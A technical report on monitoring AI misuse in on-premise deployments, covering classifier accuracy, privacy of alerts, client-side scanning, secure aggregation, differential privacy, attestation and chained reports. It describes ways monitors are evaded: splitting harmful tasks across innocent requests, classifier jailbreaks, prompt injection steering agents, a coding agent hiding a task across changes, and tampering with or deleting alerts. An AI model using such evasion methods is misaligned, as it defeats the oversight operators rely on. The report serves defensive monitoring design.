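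In the bank's made-up month, with 100 harmful requests in a million, the small model would catch 81 of them and raise about 6,100 false flags. The larger model would catch 62 and raise about 2,000. The small model would find 19 more harmful requests but raise some 4,100 more false flags, which somebody has to review. Microsoft gives only one pair of rates per model, so readers cannot tell whether the larger model would have done better with a lower threshold.

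### Harm spread over many requests

All these tests score one prompt or one exchange at a time. A careful thief would split Tuesday's request into smaller ones, perhaps asking on Monday what the columns in a network scan mean, on Wednesday for help with a login script, and on Friday, from a colleague's account, why a connection fails. If each request scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.80, the classifier raises no flag, even though all three requests concern the same twelve servers, none of which belongs to the bank.

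The operation against roughly 50 organisations in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report split up its work in the same way, on a much larger scale. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group divided tasks among agents, carried them over between sessions, and ran separate workstreams to scout government networks, look for software flaws and develop malware. A classifier that judged one agent's request would have received only a fragment of the operation.

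The group used Claude in the cloud, where Anthropic could compare accounts and ban them. The case study describes what the operators did but not which signals exposed them, so it illustrates the need for a longer view but doesn't measure how much one helps.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured part of this. It used harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and a language model played out the conversations. A classifier that read only the current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. Both were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is very generous. If the bank flagged 10% of its harmless requests, it would have about 100,000 false flags a month.

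The gap between 78% and 96% is therefore more informative than either number. But the gap may not be exactly the same elsewhere, because the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both wrote and classified the conversations. Waibl and colleagues saw a related problem when a Mistral model scored suspiciously well on prompts written by another Mistral model. After they had those prompts paraphrased, the classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%.

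In this experiment, "the whole history" also meant only one conversation. Linking several sessions or accounts is harder, and more text alone may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Classifiers that were simply given more history missed it, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

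A stored window of traffic makes such a record possible. It also lets the classifier compare new requests with what each account normally does, which is the main way to detect a stolen login. Help Net Security notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. If an account that has only ever summarised contracts starts writing network tools, the change is suspicious even when each tool is harmless.

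The length of the window determines how much of an account's earlier traffic is available for comparison. In one case in Anthropic's threat report, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. By the end, a 30-day window would hold only about nine days of the owner's earlier traffic. In another case, an attacker used stolen keys for a month and blended the requests into the owners' own traffic, so a 30-day window would eventually hold no traffic from before the attack. A bank that stores its own logs could keep them longer, or keep a short profile of each account after deleting the text.

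A classifier also can't read the entire window at once. A million requests of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, far more than a language model can take in. Software first has to pick out the requests that may belong together, for example by account, by target or by a first score that takes little compute. If a probe passed on 5.5% of requests, as in Anthropic's trial, a larger model would have 55,000 to compare instead of a million. But the thief's three questions might all score too low to get through, so the first stage has to look for connections between requests as well as high scores.

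### Agents that exceed their instructions

The nearest measurement of how well classifiers detect misbehaviour comes from work on prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in material an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows it. The agent then does something the user never asked for, even though the user has done nothing wrong.

Pramod and colleagues tried the same classifiers on these cases. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5. A classifier that read the full conversation and judged the intent of the tasks scored 0.52. When the researchers asked it to judge the agent's current action instead, the AUC rose to 0.985. On the split-up harmful tasks, the same change lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.952.

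This gives the bank a good reason to log every tool call and have the classifier judge those calls. An ordinary guard model may be a poor choice, because the ones in the experiment had no category for an agent that follows somebody else's instructions. Some newer guards, such as AgentDoG, check for risks that develop over an agent's steps.

An agent that strays without any attacker is probably harder to catch than one that obeys a hidden instruction. When the tester's agent goes on to the thirteenth server, there is no planted text for a classifier to find. A local system has an advantage here because the bank has the work order. Without a language model, the bank could write a simple rule that flags any connection to an address not listed in the order. A provider's classifier would not have that list unless somebody had put it in the prompt.

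Classifiers can also flag an attack at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. For prompt injection, the classifier that judged actions flagged within this window in about 95% of cases. For the split-up tasks, classifiers of this type did so in only 33% to 50% of cases, mostly because they flagged too early. An early flag still gives a warning, but a reviewer who opens the transcript may find only harmless preparation and dismiss the flag.

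The classifiers also flagged many conversations in which the model refused. For most of the models tested, they flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations where the model refused at the first harmful step. A provider that wants to learn about attempts may find those flags useful, but if the bank sends only a count, the provider cannot separate failed attempts from successful ones.

### Accuracy lost by running locally

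Hardware is the most obvious limit, though money can solve much of it. *Omni-UBench* (2026) scored models on moderating text, images and audio. On the combined scale, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 32.3 and a 311-billion-parameter model scored 91.9. A specially trained 7-billion-parameter guard made up much of the difference, scoring 86.0. On safety alone, however, the guard scored 67.1, while a general-purpose 30-billion-parameter model scored 87.2. A large bank can buy enough hardware for the bigger model, but a remote site with one server may have to choose as Microsoft did.

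The bank cannot see other customers' traffic, so its classifier cannot detect patterns across them. One group in Anthropic's threat report attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using much the same method each time. If someone misused the models of thirty organisations in the same way, and each organisation ran its own local classifier, the method would be new to each of them. A provider with access to all the traffic could recognise it at the second organisation and warn the other twenty-eight. With flag-only reporting, the provider could still notice thirty similar alerts in four days, but the alerts would not show the method.

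The local classifier misses less when an operation stays within one deployment. If an operation like the one against 50 organisations ran entirely on the bank's model, the bank's log would contain all of its sessions and accounts. A local classifier with a long window could then examine more of the operation than a cloud classifier that has to discard each request.

*Late updates* matter because attackers keep finding new methods while the classifier stays the same. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype classifier. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described two general weaknesses in that generation of classifiers: attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer. Four of the jailbreaks they collected worked on every target question and took an average of 27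 hours to find. Anthropic could replace the classifier in its own cloud, but a disconnected site that had installed the 2025 version and never updated it would still have both weaknesses after they were published.

A classifier can also become outdated when the main model changes. Probes are especially prone to this, because a new version of the main model may produce different activations for the same text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats this as a problem separate from the probe's original accuracy. The bank would have to update the probe and the main model together, or retest the old probe before relying on it. A guard model would still read text as before, but it may have no category for what a more capable model can now do.

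None of these studies tracked an unchanged classifier from month to month, so they do not show how fast its true positive rate falls. Storing recent traffic can limit the damage from a late update. If a new classifier arrives in March, the bank can run it over February's traffic and find attacks the old one missed. The attacker will already have the answers, but the bank will know which account to investigate.

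*Local labelled data* is the last thing missing. A developer normally improves a classifier with examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. The provider cannot collect these from content it never receives. Even with EFS, Anthropic does not train classifiers on the stored conversations, according to Help Net Security. Training can start without customer data. Sharma and colleagues used generated examples and harmless text from contractors, and no real user traffic. Setting the threshold is harder without local data. Cunningham and colleagues set one of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and it refused 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic. At a bank, where ordinary work includes fraud reports and security scans, the rate could easily be higher than intended.

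The bank could produce some labels itself. Each time its security team dismisses a flag, the bank gains another example of a harmless request that looks harmful. Examples of missed attacks are much rarer, because nobody reviews requests that the classifier did not flag. In the made-up month, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten harmful requests that the classifier missed.

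## What alerts and counts reveal about the customer

An alert reveals information even when it includes no content. The alert "Cyberattack, high severity, Tuesday, 14:05" contains none of the penetration tester's words, but anyone who reads it learns that somebody at the bank was doing something that looked like hacking at that time.

### How much information an alert holds

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If an alert has 8 possible categories and 4 possible severities, there are 32 combinations, so the two fields hold up to 5 bits (log₂ 32 = 5). A timestamp to the minute holds up to about three times as much, because 30 days contain 43,200 minutes and log₂ 43,200 is about 15.4.

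One alert can therefore hold up to 20.4 bits. The bank's 1,090 alerts in the made-up month could hold about 22,200 bits, or 2.8 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the text of a million requests.

The real amount is usually lower, because some alerts are much more common than others. If nine in ten alerts are "cyberattack, low" and the other 31 combinations share the rest equally, category and severity reveal only about 1 bit per alert on average. This average is misleading for a customer that wants to keep something private, because a "cyberattack, low" alert reveals 0.15 bits and each rare combination reveals 8.3.

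The number of bits also doesn't measure how sensitive the information is. Sensitivity depends on what the observer already knows about the customer, and the provider knows at least the customer's name.

### What an observer could infer

The observer could be an employee of the provider, a thief who has copied the provider's alert database, or a court that has ordered the provider to hand it over. In the following hypothetical cases, the observer can learn about the customer without seeing any content.

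If a law firm that normally has no biology alerts gets fourteen in March, all of low severity, its lawyers are probably reading technical documents about pathogens for a client. If only one vaccine maker is in a public dispute that month, anyone who sees the alert counts can make a good guess at who the client is, and the firm may have a duty to keep even the client's identity secret.

At a drug company, biology alerts are routine, so the observer would look for changes in their number. If the monthly count rises from 40 to 120 in June, the company may have started a new project. If it falls to 5 in September, the project may have ended, perhaps before investors have heard about it.

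The flags in both cases are false positives. Because false positives come from ordinary work, they reveal information about the customer's legitimate business. At the bank, they made up eleven of every twelve flags that month. A more accurate classifier would therefore protect confidentiality as well as save reviewers' time.

*A count can expose a single team.* Suppose a bank has had about 250 flags a week for months. A team of twelve starts using the model at the start of a week, and that week's count is 310. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about 30, so most of the extra 60 flags probably came from the new team. If only one person had joined, anyone who sees the counts could estimate how many flags that person caused.

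Timestamps are revealing because an observer can match them with outside events. For example, a bank might discover a break-in at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and its security staff might paste the attackers' malware into the model to find out what it does. The classifier might then raise eleven high-severity flags before dawn. When the bank announces the breach three weeks later, anyone with the alerts can tell when the bank found it. An observer who correctly guessed the reason for the flags at the time could have sold the bank's shares before the announcement.

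### Searching the content by changing the classifier

In all these cases, the classifier flags what it is supposed to flag. A more serious objection is that somebody could change what it looks for. This objection comes from the debate about client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer checks private files and messages and reports any matches. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, set out the case against it. Applied to the bank, their argument has six steps:

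1. The classifier has to read all the content to find the harmful part.
2. The supplier of the classifier decides what it flags, and can change this with an update.
3. The customer cannot tell what a classifier flags by examining the file, which consists mostly of learned numbers.
4. Each flag sends a message to the supplier.
5. The supplier can therefore search all the customer's content for anything it likes by shipping a new version and waiting for alerts.
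6. Governments, criminals or dishonest employees may gain control of the supplier or put pressure on it, so the customer cannot rely on the supplier's good intentions.

For example, an update could make the classifier flag any mention of a takeover of one company as "fraud, low". The alert would have the usual fields and contain no text, but the provider would learn about a deal that the bank had not announced.

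A malicious classifier could leak customer data by encoding it in the alert fields. For example, a random 12-character password drawn from the 94 printable keyboard characters contains about 79 bits. At 5 bits per alert, the classifier could send it in sixteen alerts.

Both the hidden target and the hostile update have precedents. From 2009, China required PC sellers to install Green Dam, which its makers advertised as a pornography filter. As Abelson and colleagues recount, it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take over the computer. French and Dutch police later broke into Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, by making its update server send out a doctored version of the app.

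The third step is the easiest to dispute. If the classifier is a general-purpose model that applies a written policy, the bank can read the policy but not the model, which someone could have trained to react to a secret phrase.

### Apple's photo-scanning design

The best-known attempt to answer this objection with cryptography was Apple's plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) introduced the design, and a threat review from Apple (2021) gave more detail. It worked as follows:

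1. Child-safety organisations supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those submitted by at least two organisations under different governments, makes the list unreadable and builds it into the phone's operating system.
2. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone calculates its fingerprint with an algorithm called NeuralHash. Resizing or cropping the photo should not change the fingerprint.
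3. The phone compares the fingerprint with the list through *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone.
4. The phone creates a match token, which Apple called a *safety voucher*. It holds the encrypted result, the fingerprint and a reduced version of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy. The phone uploads the voucher with the photo.
5. Apple can read a voucher only by removing two layers of encryption. One comes off if the photo matches the list. The other comes off only when the account has enough matches.

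The last step relies on *threshold secret sharing*, which splits a secret into pieces so that a certain number of them can be used to rebuild it. Apple's example uses a thousand pieces and a threshold of ten, so any ten pieces are enough to rebuild the secret, but nine reveal nothing about it.

Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches. In its tests, NeuralHash had produced 3 false matches in 100 million photos. To be safe, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photos would have one false match on average.

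Below the threshold, Apple would not learn how many matches an account had, because the phone would replace some real vouchers with synthetic ones containing only noise. Above the threshold, a second fingerprint algorithm would check the reduced images, and then Apple's reviewers would look at them. If the reviewers confirmed the match, they would disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation.

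Apple also tried to make secret changes to the list detectable. The list and the threshold would arrive only with the operating system, which is the same for everyone, so Apple could not send one person a different list. Apple would publish a short fingerprint of the whole list for users to compare with the fingerprint on their phones, and outside auditors could check how Apple had compiled the list. The cryptographer Benny Pinkas supported the design, writing in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* that it solved a very challenging problem while keeping all other photos private.

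#### Criticism and withdrawal

Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing the design but did not think it was safe. The rule about two governments was Apple's own policy, which Apple could drop under pressure. Two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same forbidden images. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company. The threshold of 30 could be lowered, and a small change would let the scanner check photos the user never uploaded.

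NeuralHash had problems too. In August 2021, researchers recovered a pre-release version and published tools for making images with matching fingerprints.

Apple had a partial answer to these points. If somebody added a political photo to the list, Apple's reviewers would see that it did not show abuse and would not report the account. An attacker would have to coerce the reviewers as well. But this safeguard depends on the reviewers seeing a version of the photo, which flag-only reporting rules out.

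Apple postponed the launch and then dropped the plan in December 2022 (IAPP, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*, 2023). In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for the plan's return, Apple (2023) said it had concluded that it could not scan in this way "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". It also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity.

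That was the critics' main argument, and Apple was now making it after having designed the published fingerprints and the audits. Apple did not explain in the letter why those safeguards would have been inadequate, and the public reaction may have influenced the company as much as the technical arguments did.

### Limiting what the supplier can change

The bank is in a stronger position than a phone owner. It negotiates a contract, employs security staff and can inspect what leaves its network. Part of the case against client-side scanning is that it searches everybody's devices without suspicion, and this applies less to a company that agrees to monitoring of its own systems. (The bank's employees, who have no say in the contract, are closer to the phone owners.)

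But a misuse classifier's target is harder to verify than Apple's, which was copies of particular images. No organisation can list every request that counts as a "cyberattack", so the classifier has to go by what a text means, and nobody can check its target against a list.

The provider could start by publishing its categories, with a definition of each, and promising in the contract to flag nothing else. The customer could then test the classifier against the definitions, but publishing them doesn't prove that the classifier follows them. Publishing the training examples would be better evidence, but Abelson and colleagues point out that this can be illegal for abuse or terrorism material. Publishing examples for a biological weapons classifier could be dangerous.

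Next, the provider could *sign and log every version*. The customer's machine would refuse any file without the provider's signature. The provider would also enter the file's fingerprint in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the bank would check that it had the same version as everyone else. This check would expose a special version made for one bank but not a hidden target in the shared version, though more customers would have a chance to notice the strange flags that target produced.

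The most useful safeguard is probably *customer approval of updates* after a trial run. Before installing a new version, the bank runs it over last month's traffic with reporting switched off. If the new version flags sixty memos about one takeover as fraud, the bank's reviewers will see that something is wrong. They do the same job as Apple's human reviewers, but they can read the full text without showing it to the provider. The trial could miss a trigger absent from last month's traffic, so the bank should also test the classifier on invented documents about its most sensitive subjects.

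A drawback of approval is that the old classifier stays in place while the bank tests the new one. A customer that is itself misusing the model could also reject every update that might catch it. The contract could set a deadline, such as fourteen days, after which the customer has to install the update or give a reason for not doing so.

The bank can also filter alerts before they leave its network. A small program could pass on only the category, severity and rounded time, and delete everything else. A malicious classifier could still encode information in the remaining fields, but a daily limit on alerts would restrict how much it could send each day. In EFS, Anthropic operates the detection, so the customer would depend on Anthropic to offer a trial run or such a filter.

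### Coarser times and small counts

Even an honest classifier's alerts can reveal client work or a break-in, so the customer may also want to send less detail. The simplest change is to use *coarse time bins*. Rounding "Tuesday, 14:05" to "Tuesday" removes 10.5 of the timestamp's 15.4 bits, and giving only the week removes about 13. Only the provider's copy needs rounding, so the bank's own security team can still get the exact time immediately.

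Rounding the timestamp doesn't help if the message itself leaves at 14:05, because someone watching the network could see it go out even without being able to decrypt it. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, suggest sending reports at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. The bank might send one every Monday morning, even when the count is zero, but the provider would then learn about Tuesday's stolen login six days late.

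*Suppression of small counts* means replacing any number below a limit with a phrase such as "fewer than 10". The law firm could then have up to nine biology alerts without revealing whether it had any. But a reader can sometimes work out the hidden number from the other figures. If a report lists 43 alerts in total, with 25 for cyberattacks, 11 for fraud and "fewer than 10" for biology, the reader can subtract to get 7. To prevent this, the customer has to hide the total or a second category too.

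Suppressing small counts also hides the cases a provider cares about most. A serious attempt to make a biological weapon might produce one alert, and the provider would see only "fewer than 10."

### Pooling counts across customers

*Secure aggregation* lets a provider learn the total for many customers without learning any one customer's count. In *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), each participant splits its number into random pieces and sends one piece to each of several servers, which add up what they receive.

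Suppose three banks have 12, 0 and 5 flags. They use two servers and do all arithmetic modulo 101, subtracting 101 whenever a result reaches 101 or more.

| | True count | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 12 | 70 | 43 |
| Bank B | 0 | 31 | 70 |
| Bank C | 5 | 88 | 18 |
| Sum, modulo 101 | 17 | 88 | 30 |

Each bank picks one piece at random and chooses the other so that the two add up to its count. Server 1 receives 70, 31 and 88, which are random numbers. The servers then publish their sums, 88 and 30, which add up to 118. Subtracting 101 gives the correct total of 17.

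The provider can run one of the servers, as long as an independent organisation runs the other and the two never share their pieces. In the simple version, a faulty or dishonest bank could ruin the total by sending two arbitrary numbers. Prio makes each participant attach a proof that its hidden number is in the allowed range, which the servers can check without seeing the number. The proof cannot show that the number is true, so a bank with 12 flags could still report 0.

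The Internet Engineering Task Force is standardizing this kind of system as the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), which was still a draft in October 2026. DAP uses two servers and sets a minimum batch size, so that nobody can get a total for too few reports.

A minimum batch size may not protect a customer's count if the provider controls some of the participants. If nine of ten reports come from fake customers, the provider can subtract their known values and get the tenth customer's count. A server that chooses which reports go into a batch could also fill it with reports from one customer. Geoghegan and colleagues recommend authenticating participants and having each server check that a batch contains enough different participants. Business customers already have contracts and accounts, so they should be easier to authenticate than anonymous phone users.

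#### Threshold reporting

Pooling a number doesn't help the provider recognise a new attack method, but *threshold reporting* can, because it reveals a value once enough participants have sent it. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this type that the browser company Brave helped to develop.

Suppose somebody uses the same jailbreak against many organisations, each with its own classifier. The classifiers could turn the jailbreak's fixed wording into a short fingerprint and report it under a threshold of ten:

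1. A customer's machine contacts a *randomness server*, which helps it convert the fingerprint into a random-looking number without seeing the fingerprint. Every customer with the same fingerprint gets the same number.
2. The machine derives an encryption key from this number and encrypts the fingerprint.
3. It sends the encrypted fingerprint to a separate collection server, along with one share of the secret behind the key and a tag. Reports of the same fingerprint have the same tag.
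4. The collection server groups reports by tag. Once it has ten shares in a group, it can rebuild the key and read the fingerprint.

In tests by Davidson and colleagues, the server processed a million reports in about 20 seconds. Getting the classifiers to produce matching fingerprints is harder, because changing a single character would normally change the fingerprint. The classifiers would have to remove the parts an attacker can easily vary before calculating the fingerprint.

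STAR leaks a little information even below the threshold, because the tags show how many customers have reported the same value before the provider can read it. It also doesn't stop a dishonest provider from using nine fake customers to report a guessed value, so that one genuine report of that value would reach the threshold. There are only 32 combinations of category and severity, so the provider could try them all. The fingerprint of a jailbreak it has never seen would be much harder to guess.

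### Adding noise to repeated counts

Pooling hides who contributed to a total, but the exact total can still change visibly when one customer joins. *Differential privacy* addresses this by adding random noise. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data *D* and *D′* that differ in one protected item, and for any set of results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

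With ε = 0.5, for example, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with the item as without it, so seeing the result tells an observer little about whether the item was there. For a count, a standard method is

released count = true count + Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε.

Here Δ is the largest change that one protected item can make to the count. Laplace noise is symmetric around zero, with small values more likely than large ones, and its standard deviation is 1.41 times its scale.

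The amount of noise depends heavily on what the bank wants to protect. For a true weekly count of 250 and ε = 0.5, the possibilities include:

| What the noise hides | Δ | Noise scale | Range of 95% of released counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 1 | 2 | 244 to 256 |
| One employee, with at most 20 flags counted | 20 | 40 | 130 to 370 |
| One team, with at most 60 flags counted | 60 | 120 | 0 to 610 |

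(The last range treats negative results as zero.) The noise needed to hide a single flag barely reduces the count's accuracy, but it wouldn't hide the new team of twelve. Enough noise to hide the team makes a single week's count nearly useless.

Reporting the count every week weakens the protection that noise provides. Suppose the bank chooses the employee-level noise, which has a standard deviation of 57. In any one week, that noise hides the team's 60 extra flags fairly well. But a provider could compare the average weekly counts for the 26 weeks before and after the team arrived. The noise in that comparison has a standard deviation of only about 16, so the 60 extra flags stand out again. Protecting someone who contributes every week requires either more noise each week or fewer reports.

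*Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) studies what happens when statistics are published repeatedly as new data arrives. *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2010) describes a private counter that releases a running total at every step. The counter's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

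The method groups the time steps into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise to each block once. A running total is then the sum of only a few blocks. For 52 weeks, it is the sum of one block of 32 weeks, one of 16 and one of 4. Each week belongs to up to six blocks, so each block needs six times the noise of a single weekly count.

For weekly reports, using blocks makes the yearly total noisier than adding up 52 separately noised counts. If the noise hides one flag with ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 29 with blocks and 20 without. For hourly reports like AI Guard's, blocks are much better, with a standard deviation of about 89 compared with 265. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022) later worked out the exact constants in such error bounds. A customer would need these constants to choose between methods for a small number of reports.

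The bank can add the noise itself before sending anything, so it doesn't have to trust the provider. This works best with very large groups. Even a million phones can be too few in an example from Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, where 1% of the phones have a sensitive app. Each phone reports whether it has the app, but gives the wrong answer 49% of the time. About one time in three, the phone company will conclude that nobody has it.

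Adding noise to each customer's report makes the total less reliable when there are few customers, and an AI provider has far fewer business customers than a phone company has phones. If 1,000 customers reported whether they had had a severe alert that week, and each randomly gave the wrong answer 25% of the time, the estimated total would have a standard deviation of about 27. Ten customers with real alerts would be too few to distinguish from the noise. Adding noise only to the pooled total is much more accurate, and DAP lets each server add its own noise so that one dishonest server cannot remove it all.

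### When the provider needs to act on one account

These methods protect the customer by making it harder to link a flag to an account, but a provider needs that link to stop a thief.

| Method | What the provider can still learn | Can it act on one account? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly time bins | Category and severity for each customer | Yes, but later |
| Suppression of small counts | Larger counts for each customer | Only after many flags |
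| Prio or DAP | The total for a group | No |
| STAR | A value that many customers have reported | No, unless the reports include names |
| Noise on one customer's count | Large changes at that customer | Rarely |

In the hypothetical month, the bank's classifier correctly flagged 90 harmful requests, or about 21 a week. If they all came from one thief using an employee's login, the noise added to hide that employee's activity would also hide the thief's. Differential privacy adds noise without identifying who is misusing the system, so it can't exempt them. If the provider received only a total pooled across customers, it would not know which customer to contact.

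Neither Private Safety Processing nor EFS could replace its alerts with pooled counts, because enforcement and transcript review both concern a particular customer.

The bank could compromise, as Apple's design did, by keeping its alerts unreadable until enough had built up. Apple's threshold applied to one account, unlike STAR's, so Apple would learn nothing about most people but could still act against someone with many matches. A threshold of 30 for all flags would be pointless, because the bank has more than that on an average day. But if high-severity false flags occurred only twice a month on average, they would reach a monthly threshold of ten by chance about once in 20,000 months.

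The bank could then send low-severity flags only as pooled, noisy totals and use the threshold for severe ones. However, an attacker who made nine severe requests a month would stay hidden, and for biological weapons even one request may be too many. Alerts about biological weapons would therefore have to go to the provider immediately with the customer's name attached, and those same alerts could expose the law firm's client.

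## Whether the provider can trust that all flags are reported

If the bank reports no alerts about biological weapons in March, the provider can't tell from this report alone whether nobody tried to make such a weapon, the classifier was switched off for a week, or somebody deleted the only alert.

In a common category, the provider would notice if every flag were missing. The bank's classifier should raise about 1,000 false flags a month, so a total of zero almost certainly means that something has broken. But if somebody removed only the 90 true flags, the remaining 1,000 or so would look like a quiet month. For biological weapons, the normal count may well be zero, so even removing every flag would look normal.

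The provider can believe a zero only if four claims are true, and each can fail without the others:

| Claim | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|
| The classifier scored every request | A second copy of the model runs without a classifier |
| The right version of the classifier ran | Somebody keeps last year's version, or raises the threshold to 0.99 |
| Nobody altered the verdict | A script changes Tuesday's score from 0.87 to 0.12 before the alert goes out |
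| The report arrived | A firewall blocks it, or an administrator deletes it from the queue |

Any of these failures can happen by accident. A full disk or an expired certificate can stop reports as effectively as sabotage, and such accidents are probably much more common.

### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets someone outside the building, here the provider, check which software an enclave is running. The check relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash.

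1. The chip maker equips each processor with a secret signing key and publishes a certificate with which anyone can check its signatures.
2. The bank starts the enclave, and the processor hashes the software that it loads.
3. The provider sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs the hash together with this number and sends them back.
5. The provider checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hash with its list of approved versions. The random number proves that the answer is new, so the bank cannot replay one from last month.

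This hash may not cover the classifier's weights, its learned numbers, because the software often loads them later from a separate file. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to include them for a proprietary language model. When the program that runs the model loads the weights, it adds their hash to the signed statement without revealing the weights. The program is open source, so the provider can confirm that it hashes the weights correctly. A separate enclave can run a benchmark on the same weights and certify the score. The bank could then confirm that the classifier on its machine is the one that did well in an independent test.

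The settings need the same treatment. Even a classifier with the correct weights would let Tuesday's request through if its threshold were set to 0.99. If the classifier is a general-purpose model applying a written policy, someone could also weaken it by editing a sentence of that policy. Microsoft's Azure cloud has a service that addresses part of this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

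The checks take little time. *OpenPcc* (2026) is an open-source prototype that attests both the main processor and the graphics processor and keeps tamper-proof logs of the software. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100, it increased the graphics processor's time per request by less than 10%. That figure excludes the slowdown from the enclave hardware. The bank may not need a graphics processor for a small classifier, since *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that enclaves on ordinary processors can be more cost-efficient than those on the H100.

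Attestation can show that the right classifier is running, but not that requests are being sent to it. The bank could run an attested classifier in one rack and an unmonitored copy of the model in another.

### Releasing the model only together with its classifier

The provider can close this gap by making sure that the bank never has a usable copy of the model outside the enclave. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar procedure for protecting a company's model from the people who run the servers. With a classifier added, it would work like this:

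1. The provider builds one software package containing the program that runs the model, the classifier and a reporting program. Within the package, a request cannot get an answer without also going to the classifier.
2. The provider encrypts the model's weights and delivers them to the bank, which cannot use them in this form.
3. The bank starts the package in an enclave. The enclave and the provider's key server attest to each other.
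4. If the hash matches an approved package, the key server sends the decryption key to the enclave over a channel that the bank cannot read.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and begins to answer requests.

If the bank removes the classifier from the package, the hash changes and the bank never receives the decryption key. The protected area must also include the graphics processors, because the decrypted weights pass through them. A large model may need many of these processors.

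The parts of this design exist, but no provider is known to have combined them to monitor misuse on-premise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting user data and protecting model weights as two aspects of one problem. In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that attestation and confidential computing can support strong safety measures as well as privacy.

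The provider could also make the key temporary, so that the enclave stops after, for example, 250,000 requests (about a week of the bank's traffic) unless the key server renews the key. A limit on requests is safer than a limit on days, because the bank may control the clock that the enclave reads. But a disconnected site like the one at Los Alamos cannot contact a key server, so someone would have to carry in each renewal, or the site would have to keep a long-lasting key that the provider could not withdraw.

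To the bank, this looks like a sealed box that reads everything and sends out messages. *Tyche* (2025) offers a partial answer, for a cloud in which the user, the model's owner and the company running the servers all distrust one another. It puts the model's software in an inner compartment that can communicate only through an outer one, so the software cannot send prompts anywhere by itself. Each party can use attestation to check the parts it cares about. The bank could control the outer compartment and examine every outgoing alert, but it could then also withhold alerts from the provider.

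### Signed, numbered and chained reports

The bank's network will always be able to block a message, so the aim is to make a missing message obvious. The enclave can do this by sending a report every day, including days with nothing to report. Each report contains:

- a number, one higher than the day before
- the number of requests the classifier scored
- the alerts or counts, if any
- the hash of the previous report
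- a signature made with a key that exists only inside the enclave

The hashes form a chain:

hash of report *n* = H(contents of report *n*, hash of report *n* − 1),

where H is the function that calculates the hash. A change to any old report changes every hash after it.

Say Monday's report is number 211, and Tuesday's alert is in number 212. An administrator who edits the alert out of 212 invalidates the signature. If he deletes the whole report, the provider receives 211 and then 213. He cannot renumber 213, because that would invalidate its signature too. If he blocks everything from Tuesday on, the provider notices on Wednesday that the daily message has not come.

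Signatures and numbers alone would expose all of these changes. The chain helps when the bank and the provider later disagree about an old report, or when a disconnected site exports a month of reports at once. Both sides can recalculate the hashes and find the first report where their copies differ.

Restoring a backup is harder to detect. The administrator could block report 212, restore the enclave to its Monday night state, and have it produce a second report 212 without the alert. A hardware counter that only goes up would prevent this. Without one, the enclave would at least need a new decryption key after each restart, so the provider would know about the restart. The provider could not tell a rollback from a crash, but a crash after every serious flag would look suspicious.

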